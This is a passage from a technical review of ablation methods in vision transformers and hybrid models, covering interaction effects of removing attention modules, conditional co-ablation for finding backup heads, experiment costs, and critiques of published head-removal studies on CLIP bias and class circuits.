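The strongest interaction was between the first two attention modules of the third stage. Removing them separately caused losses of 1.13 and 0.58 points, and removing them together caused a loss of about 3.87, an interaction of 2.16 points. Aligned nulls at the same two places gave an interaction of 1.32, so most of the excess came from two large disturbances pointing in similar directions. In the next three strongest pairs, the real ablation exceeded its aligned null by less than 0.1 points. A control with separate shuffles would have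 led to the opposite conclusion, because its interactions were close to zero in all four pairs.

Pairwise interactions can't explain all of the extra damage from removing the six attention modules together, which exceeds the sum of their individual damages by 17.6 points. Among the four strongest attention pairs, interactions ranged from 0.49 to 2.16 points. Even if three of the 15 pairs had interactions of 2.16 points and the other twelve had 0.49, the total would be only 12.4 points. At least five points must come from interactions among three or more modules, which a pairwise study can't detect.

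#### A result for hybrids only

Kousar and Zia ran these group and pair tests only on MambaVision. They ablated DeiT-Small and Swin-T, the two models without Mamba modules, one module at a time, so their results don't show that the effects of removing attention layers from a plain vision transformer compound by a factor of seven.

DeiT-Small cannot reach such a factor. Its twelve single ablations reduce accuracy by a total of 25.2 points, and the unmodified model has an accuracy of 79.85%, so the ratio would be only 3.2 even if removing all twelve attention layers reduced accuracy to zero. The limit for the attention modules of MambaVision-T is about 28, because removing any one of them does so little damage. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how little accuracy the model loses when each module is removed alone, and the interaction in logits is a better way to compare models whose single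 ablations do different amounts of damage.

As with the single ablations, depth could also explain why the attention group does far more joint damage than the Mamba group.

### Removing layers from plain vision transformers

Most evidence on removing components together from plain vision transformers comes from studies that delete whole blocks. Deleting a block amounts to zero-ablating its attention and MLP layers together.

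Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found early on that vision transformers tolerate the removal of almost any single layer. They also found that activations in the later layers are highly correlated, yet those layers are still important for classification. The later layers change the patch tokens only slightly and mainly consolidate information in the class token.

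A model that tolerates the removal of one component may not tolerate the removal of several. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports the effect of deleting random sets of blocks, with ten draws for each number of blocks. ViT-B, which has 12 blocks, had close to zero accuracy after losing a third of them. ViT-L, which has twice as many, still had about 75% accuracy after losing the same proportion.

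The collapse of ViT-B looks like a strong interaction between blocks. If the effects of removing each block simply added up, a model with 80% accuracy would have to lose about 20 points per block, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost any single layer can be removed with little damage. One indispensable block can't explain the collapse either, because two thirds of the random draws of four blocks would leave that block in place and keep the average accuracy high. The comparison is rough, since the two studies may have used different versions of ViT-B. Some of the collapse may also come from losing the blocks' constant outputs, and repeating the experiment with mean ablation would test this.

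More recently, researchers have chosen which blocks to remove instead of drawing them at random. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output and deleted the layers that changed their input least. They deleted 20% of the 40 blocks in DINOv2-Giant without retraining and lost less than 1% of the original ImageNet accuracy.

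Those eight blocks are a favourable sample, so the result doesn't predict how much performance would drop if a random eight were removed. It does show that the damage from joint removal need not compound badly in a deep model. The 2021 study reveals a weakness in the method. Averaging similarity over all tokens can make a late layer look dispensable if it hardly changes the 196 patch tokens but makes an important change to the class token.

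Viespoli and Nanni also found that removing entire blocks from DINOv2 did less harm than removing individual attention or MLP layers, which may be an example of a negative interaction. An MLP may depend on the attention layer just before it, so that deleting only one leaves the other with unsuitable input. But the two approaches also select different layers, which could account for some of the difference. The more redundant type of layer varied between the vision models, whereas earlier work on language models had found that it was always attention.

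They also trained new linear classifiers on the shortened networks, with all other weights frozen. This recovered the accuracy of the full model and, on several specialised image collections, exceeded it. Some of the evidence was therefore still in the final tokens, in a form that the old classifier could not use. An ablation study could use the same test to distinguish missing content from a harmful shift of the residual stream.

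#### Where a skipped layer makes a difference

Accuracy shows only the end result of a deletion. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, instead mapped how the loss of one block spreads through the blocks after it. They skipped block s and measured the change in the residual stream at each later point j:

δ(s, j) = average of ‖hⱼ − h̄ⱼ‖ / ‖hⱼ‖

Here hⱼ is a patch token's vector in the unmodified model, and h̄ⱼ is the same token's vector when block s is skipped. The average covers the patch tokens of 512 ImageNet images and excludes the class token.

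Directly after the skipped block, δ is the relative size of what the block would have added. If δ grows in later layers, those layers amplify the difference. If it shrinks, they may be restoring what was lost, or the residual stream vector may have become longer, which makes the same difference a smaller fraction of it. For example, δ would fall from 20% to 5% without any repair if the vector became four times as long. Recording the numerator and denominator separately would distinguish these two cases.

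Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used the maps to compare ViT-L models trained with all 24 layers from the start with ones that started with four and grew by inserting copies of their own layers. In grown models trained by reconstructing hidden patches (MAE), skipping the earliest layers changed the later stream much more than in the fixed-depth model, and this effect persisted to the final layer. Skipping late layers generally changed it less. Grown DINOv3 models showed the same pattern in a weaker form. The architecture was identical in each comparison, so training alone can change how strongly later layers depend on an early one.

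These maps can't show an interaction because they are made by skipping one block at a time, and they measure change rather than damage. Grown models would be a good place to look for an interaction, because each inserted layer starts as an exact copy of another and the experimenters know which layers were once identical. Skipping an original and its copy together, then comparing the result with skipping each alone, would show whether any redundancy survives training.

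### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every pair is wasteful if the goal is to find which components would take over from a particular set of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a more direct search in language models. The experimenter chooses a primary set S, such as three heads known to support a behaviour, and the algorithm scores every other head u by how much more its removal matters after S has been removed.

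1. Run the unmodified model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Ablate the whole primary set S and record the new logits.
4. Ablate S and u together for each candidate, and record the change from the logits in step 3, δ(u | S).
5. Subtract the size of δ(u) from the size of δ(u | S), and rank the candidates by the result, largest growth first.

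The size of a change v is a variance across the possible answers, weighted by the probabilities p that the unmodified model gave them:

E(v) = average over inputs of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

Adding the same amount to every logit gives a size of zero, as it should. The formula doesn't require correct labels. In an image classifier, the sum would run over the 1,000 classes.

The subtraction in step 5 separates backups from heads that always matter. A head that always matters has a large effect whether or not S is present, so its score is near zero. A backup has a small effect while S is present and a large one after S is removed. This growth in effect includes the interactions of every order between u and the members of S, so the method would also find a backup that responds only when all three primary heads are missing.

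#### Why the unmodified model can't reveal a dormant backup

A simple formula illustrates the problem. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, let b be the activation of a backup head (1 normally, 0 when ablated), and let w be a change in the logits, such as 3 more for "cat":

logits = rest + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

In the unmodified model, q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whether b is 1 or 0, and ablating the backup changes nothing. The gradient of the logits with respect to b is (1 − q) × w, which is also zero, so methods that estimate importance from gradients also miss the backup. A head with the same activation that is connected to nothing would give identical measurements. Once the primary set is ablated, q is 0 and the logits depend entirely on b, while the unconnected head still has no effect.

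The proof covers scores that use a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the unmodified model, but not measurements that relate heads to one another or use the same head's behaviour on other inputs. Real backups may also not be completely dormant, as the earlier GPT-2 small example showed.

#### The test on GPT-2 small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests the method on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. The candidates are the eight known backup heads, which are the correct answers, and the remaining 133 heads. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one. Guessing gives 0.5.

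| Score | Uses the model with the name movers removed? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | No | 0.665 |
| Size of δ(u \| S) alone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth from δ(u) to δ(u \| S) | Yes | 0.941 |

The gap between the last two rows shows that the subtraction helps. Many of the heads that matter after the removal also mattered before it. The result also depends on choosing the right primary set. ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40 with other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, so the method is not just finding heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

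A high ROC-AUC can still leave many false alarms when only 8 of 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for the best gradient-based score. Ranking heads in the unmodified model by how often they are active together with the name movers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.93, close to the 0.941 for conditional co-ablation. The advantage of 0.941 over 0.665 is therefore over scores for single heads, not over every measurement made without ablation. However, removing the heads chosen by co-activation reproduced the effect of removing the true backups less well.

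Growth in a head's effect doesn't prove that the head was repairing anything. In the earlier toy model, the effect of B grows from 0 to 5 with self-repair and from 0 to 6 with passive redundancy. (With saturation it stays at 3, so saturation won't look like repair in a method based on logits.) *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore also includes the holding test, which does show active repair when the name movers are removed. Holding the known backups at their original outputs after that removal lowered the margin between the correct and the wrong name by another 0.57 logits. Holding the eight heads with the largest growth lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 ± 0.37 for eight random heads.

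Normalisation adds some spurious growth to the heads' effects. When it enlarges every remaining contribution by 5%, every head's effect grows by about 10% in size, because E squares the contribution. Holding the normalisation scales fixed raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

The evidence outside this one task is weaker. In 11 of 12 further cases, which involved several kinds of heads, the growth scores agreed in rank with directly measured repair, but the average agreement was only 0.123 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the tests used language models that predict the next word. The algorithm does not require text, so one could apply it to a vision transformer by taking the heads with the largest direct effects as the primary set. It is unknown whether vision transformers contain dormant backups of this kind.

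### What each test costs

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, and each ablation needs its own run over the test images. Testing each head alone takes 144 runs, plus one for the unmodified model. Testing every pair takes 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 ablation runs, and testing every set of three takes 487,344.

Conditional co-ablation needs two runs per candidate, plus two reference runs shared by all candidates. With three primary heads, there are 141 candidates, which makes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 runs. The times in the table assume two minutes per run, which is how long Kousar and Zia needed for MambaVision-T on 50,000 images.

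| Test | Runs | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head alone | 145 | 4.8 hours | Any contribution that other heads can cover |
| Every pair, plus the single runs | 10,441 | 14.5 days | Contributions that three or more heads share |
| All heads of each layer together, plus the single runs | 157 | 5.2 hours | Which heads in a layer interact, and heads that cover for each other across layers |
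| Conditional co-ablation for one set of three heads | 284 | 9.5 hours | Backups for any head outside the chosen set |

Adding ten size-matched nulls as controls for each ablation would extend the pair tests from 14.5 days to about five months. Testing 10,296 pairs also creates a statistical problem, because about 515 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for this makes small interactions hard to detect. Interactions are also noisier than single damage measurements, because each combines three of them.

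Testing only pairs in the same layer or in neighbouring layers would reduce the number to 2,376. The MambaVision results give some support to this shortcut, since most of the interacting pairs were neighbours. But the shortcut would miss, for example, a head in layer 11 that takes over from one in layer 6.

Later conditional tests need fewer runs because they can reuse the single runs for all 144 heads. Each new set of three primary heads then needs only 142 more runs. The holding test adds one run for each candidate that looks like a backup, so checking the top eight would take another 16 minutes.

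## What published head-removal studies can claim

Most vision studies that remove attention heads do so to improve a model, trace a bias or find the parts that recognise a class, rather than to study ablation itself. They use the effect of removal as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on choices that the papers often treat as details.

The table compares four recent studies, three of which have come up before. In the fourth, *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections between components that a vision transformer needs to recognise a single class.

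| Study | Model | Unit | Replacement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* | CLIP and Chinese-CLIP | Single heads and groups of heads | The head's own output with less attention to the patches | No random heads |
| *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* | CLIP ViT-L-14 | Four heads for gender, three for age | Mean, in the final sum only | Random heads from the same layers, 10 draws |
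| Takatsuki and colleagues | CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Single heads, then growing groups | Unspecified | For the groups only: random heads from the same layers, 50 draws |
| Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Connections | Activation from the same image without the object | Equally many random connections |

### What the replacements leave in

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* introduces the Attention Ablation Technique, which changes a head's attention weights instead of overwriting its output. The technique multiplies the weights on all image patches by 0.1, then rescales each row to sum to one.

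Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the class token and 90% to the patches. The intervention first cuts the patches' share to 9%, then rescales both shares to sum to 100%, leaving about 53% on the class token and 47% on the patches. If the head had started with an even split, the patches would end up with only about 9%. The same setting is therefore a mild change for some heads and close to removal for others. Even in the second case, the head still copies the class token, which contains information about the image.

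The experimenters also tried factors other than 0.1. In a Chinese-CLIP model, retrieval improved as they lowered the factor from 1 to 0.1, then got worse as they lowered it further to 0.02. If the heads only did harm, suppressing them further should have helped more. They may instead supply useful information too strongly, or the smaller factors may disturb later layers more.

The gains themselves are convincing. In the Chinese-CLIP ViT-B, which has 144 heads, the experimenters suppressed one head at a time and measured average recall, which is how often the right image appears among the top results for a caption. Suppressing the best single head raised recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, and suppressing the worst lowered it by 3.7 points. Suppressing together all the heads that had each raised recall when suppressed alone produced a gain of 2.6 points on the images used to choose them and 1.5 points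 on separate test images. The individual gains overlap heavily, since those of the best five heads alone add up to 4.6 points.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate groups of heads, found better combinations to suppress, containing 28% to 40% of the heads depending on the model. Suppressing them in ordinary CLIP raised recall for captions from the MS COCO test set by 1.9 to 2.6 points. The paper's largest gain was 11.1 points, for a Chinese-CLIP ViT-H in which gradient descent set a separate factor for each head.

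Replacement damage is unlikely to explain these gains because it normally makes a model worse. The results therefore still support the conclusion that giving some heads less access to the patches improves retrieval of photographs. However, the paper's description of these heads as detrimental is too general. Suppressing the heads chosen by the genetic algorithm lowered recall from 17.1% to 14.6% on images of code, calculations and Chinese text, so the heads were evidently useful for those images.

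The share of suppressed heads is also a poor estimate of how many are harmful or redundant. A genetic algorithm's selection step doesn't favor keeping or suppressing a head that makes no difference, so neutral heads can end up in either group. Suppressing the same number of random heads from the same layers would show how much the choice of heads matters.

Żukowska and colleagues take their replacement activations from an edited copy of the same photograph. One step outlines the object and another fills the gap with plausible background, so a photograph of a zebra becomes one of empty grassland. This is a form of counterfactual ablation, and they edit photographs because matching pairs are rare. They chose this method to keep activations close to ordinary ones, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the missing object and not from an off-distribution activation. Connections that carry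 only background information hardly change, so the search tends to leave them out.

They compared only two rules for discarding a connection, one based on the logit of the target class and the other on the whole distribution of predictions. They did not test zeros, means or activations from other images as replacements, so nobody knows whether a different choice would produce the same circuits.

The choice could affect their main result. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their class almost perfectly, but the other 90% still carried information about the background. If the model uses grassland to recognise zebras, replacing those connections with their mean values could lower accuracy and require a larger circuit. The result supports the claim that a small set of connections is enough to add the object when the model already has the background,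 but it does not show that the set is enough without the background.

### Effects that beat a matched control

The fairness audit in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The researchers measured such gaps with Cramér's V, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the association is complete. They compared each head's output with the vectors for phrases such as "female person" and selected four heads from the last three layers.

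Mean-ablating the four heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. With four random heads from the same layers, V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over ten draws. None of those draws can have lowered V by close to 0.019, because even one such drop among nine unchanged draws would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.006.

The comparison is still biased towards the selected heads, because the experimenters chose them using the same images as in the final test. They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. The random sets were not selected in this way. If their effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 independent sets would lower V by about 0.007. Selection therefore probably does not explain the whole effect,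 but a test on separate images would show whether it does.

The result is clearest for one head in the last layer, L23H4. Ablating it alone lowered V among doctors from 0.399 to 0.237. CLIP then correctly classified 26.3% of female doctors, up from 13.4%, and 38.3% of male doctors, up from 37.2%.

As in the original CLIP decomposition, the experimenters replaced only the heads' direct contributions and did not rerun later layers. This should matter less for L23H4 than for the other heads, because only one MLP and the final normalisation come after it. Fully ablating the two selected heads in layer 21 could give quite different results, since two more attention layers could change their outputs in response.

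The audit provides good evidence that L23H4 contributes to the model mistaking female doctors for nurses. Its broader claim that gender bias is concentrated in four heads is weaker, because removing them left 95% of the average V. The ablation also moved some of the errors elsewhere and lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points. The paper therefore recommends ablation as a diagnostic test, not as a way to remove bias.

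A control can also show that part of an effect is not specific to the chosen circuit. Żukowska and colleagues made CLIP less likely to match harmless photographs with captions containing words for weapons by subtracting a weapon-related direction from the signals along their circuits' connections. For the assault-rifle circuit, the rate of such mismatches fell from 11.68% to 5.15%. Doing the same along equally many random connections lowered it to 9.09%, so about 40% of the reduction did not depend on finding the right connections.

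The remaining 3.9 points are evidence that the circuit matters, but the control matches only the number of connections, not the size of the disturbance.

The same paper reports that this kind of intervention reduced the success of misleading text in images from 39.1% to 2.8%. The experimenters chose the strength of the intervention to reduce success by 90%, so the accompanying drop in accuracy on ordinary images, from 57.0% to 55.8%, is more informative.

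Takatsuki and colleagues ran a control for groups of heads. Their method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, turns a head's direct contribution into a picture. They pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and used a vision-language model to find heads whose pictures showed it. Then they ablated those heads one after another, starting with the last layer, and CLIP's output moved towards its output for the original photograph. For the control, they ablated heads chosen at random from those in the same layers whose pictures did not show the object, and the output moved less far in that direction.

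The experimenters removed heads starting from the last layer, so by the time they removed an earlier head, the selected heads in later layers were already gone and could not compensate for its loss. The result supports the claim that the selected heads together carry information about the added object, but it does not show what each head contributes.

### Removals that change little

Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that the Hydra effect is the likely reason ablating some seemingly important heads did little damage, but they do not test this. Those heads may instead contribute only a weak signal. A detail of the method gives this alternative some support, since the pictures were noisy when the researchers amplified a head's contribution only slightly and stable when they amplified it more than tenfold.

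*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports a null result, for a head in chest X-ray models. In 62% of clinical images, the head placed 34.6% of its attention on patches with annotation marks, which should be irrelevant to the diagnosis. After the experimenters painted over the marks, its attention to the corners of the image fell in 158 of 200 cases. Ablating the head in two classifiers changed only 0.5% and 5.0% of their predictions on 200 images. Images with spurious marks were not affected significantly more than normal ones (p = 0.435).

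The paper concludes that single-head ablation cannot detect the problem because transformers spread information over several heads. That may be true, but this test could hardly have detected the problem either way. Only one prediction in 200 changed (0.5%), and no statistical test can link a single change to one kind of image. Painting over the marks shows that they attract the head's attention, but not that the classifier uses the information the head takes from them.

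A positive result is more informative than a null result. If removing a head changes an outcome more than a well-matched control does, the head's content probably contributed to that outcome in the unmodified model. Self-repair would normally have made the effect smaller. If a study finds no change after removing the head, the model may not use it, but another component may have supplied the same information, the metric may not capture the change, or the sample may have been too small.

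A null result is stronger evidence that a head is unimportant if the head's direct effect is also close to zero and removing it together with likely backups does no more harm than removing the backups alone. The experimenter also needs enough images to rule out a meaningful effect.

Methods that trace circuits from the unmodified model can also miss unused capacity. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trace how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract concepts such as anger through concrete ones such as fire. Their method weights each connection by the sender's activation times the receiver's sensitivity to it, so it would miss a dormant backup for the same reason other gradient-based scores do.

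The search for class circuits has a similar limitation. Żukowska and colleagues test connections one at a time and permanently discard any whose replacement barely changes the target logit. If two connections both carry evidence of a zebra's stripes and either is enough, the search discards whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because nothing else now supplies that evidence. The finished circuit therefore omits a connection that carries the evidence in the unmodified model.

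This may be why the circuits vary. The experimenters searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 images each time. The overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either, was usually 0.6 to 0.8. If two circuits are the same size, that overlap means 75% to 89% of each circuit's connections are also in the other.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. The choice of images must also contribute, because the overlap rose steadily as they increased each sample from 8 to 128 images. Repeating the search on the same images in a different order would help separate the two causes.

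### Is age bias diffuse?

The fairness audit reached a different conclusion for age than for gender. Ablating three selected heads lowered the average V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads raised it slightly, to 0.226 ± 0.001. But for security guards, the occupation with the largest age gap, ablating the same three heads raised V from 0.238 to 0.247. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* suggests that CLIP encodes age bias more diffusely than gender bias, but acknowledges that its method of ranking heads may work less well for age.

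Compensation, an obvious alternative explanation given the results from language models, could not have come from active self-repair here, because no later component ran again. Other heads could still mask the effect without changing their outputs. If ten heads all push the prediction for an older guard towards the wrong occupation, removing three may leave the prediction unchanged. In a fixed sum, however, this redundancy is a form of diffuse encoding, so the two are not competing explanations.

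More seriously, the ranking may have picked the wrong heads. L23H4, the head that mattered most for gender, is also one of the three "age" heads. Removing the three lowered V for gender by 0.015, over seven times as much as for age. The paper attributes most of this to L23H4, so at least one of the three seems to affect gender more than age.

The bias could also depend on an earlier head or MLP that passes information about age to later heads. Replacing terms in the final sum cannot reveal this indirect effect.

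Only 29 of the 648 guards belong to the older group, too few to decide between these explanations. CLIP classified 13 of them correctly before the ablation and 13 afterwards, and one more correct answer would have raised the rate by 3.4 percentage points.

Cramér's V adds a further difficulty, because chance differences between groups keep it above zero even when there is no bias. With three age groups and predictions spread over K occupations, the value to expect from chance is roughly

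V = √( 2(K − 1) / (2N) ) = √( (K − 1) / N )

where N is the number of images. If CLIP spread its predictions for the 648 guards over 20 occupations, V would be about 0.17 without any age bias. Removing all the bias would then lower V only from 0.238 to about 0.17. Shuffling the age labels many times would give the actual floor.

The audit therefore shows that the direct contributions of these three heads explain little of the measured age gap, but not that the bias is diffuse. Because the method needs no new runs of the model, the experimenters could test all 384 heads individually on half of the images, then replace the most influential ones in increasingly large groups on the other half. If V fell steeply after a few heads were replaced, that would mean the original ranking had missed them. A slow fall would support the diffuse account, as long as V still fell faster than it did with random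 groups.

### What a study should report

These cases suggest some information that authors should give so that others can check a claim about a component:

- They should state the exact replacement, where it enters the network and which images supplied it. Takatsuki and colleagues do not say what replaced a head's output, so readers cannot judge how much the ablation disturbed later layers. Repeating the main result with a second baseline would show whether it depends on the first.
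- They should say whether later layers ran again. If the claim is about what a head does in the whole model, they should report both its direct and its total effect. For the four gender heads, a full ablation would need only one more pass over the photographs.
- A control should match the layers, the number of components and, if possible, the size of the disturbance. Ten random draws are too few for a test based on rank alone, because even a result better than all ten has a one-in-eleven chance of occurring by luck. At least 19 draws are necessary to reach the usual 5% threshold.
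- Authors should choose components on one set of images and measure the effect on another. They should also try a different kind of image before calling a head harmful, since heads that hurt retrieval of photographs helped with images of code.
- For a null result, they should give the number of changed predictions and a confidence interval for the effect. If they conclude that the model does not use a head, they should also remove it together with the components most likely to replace it.
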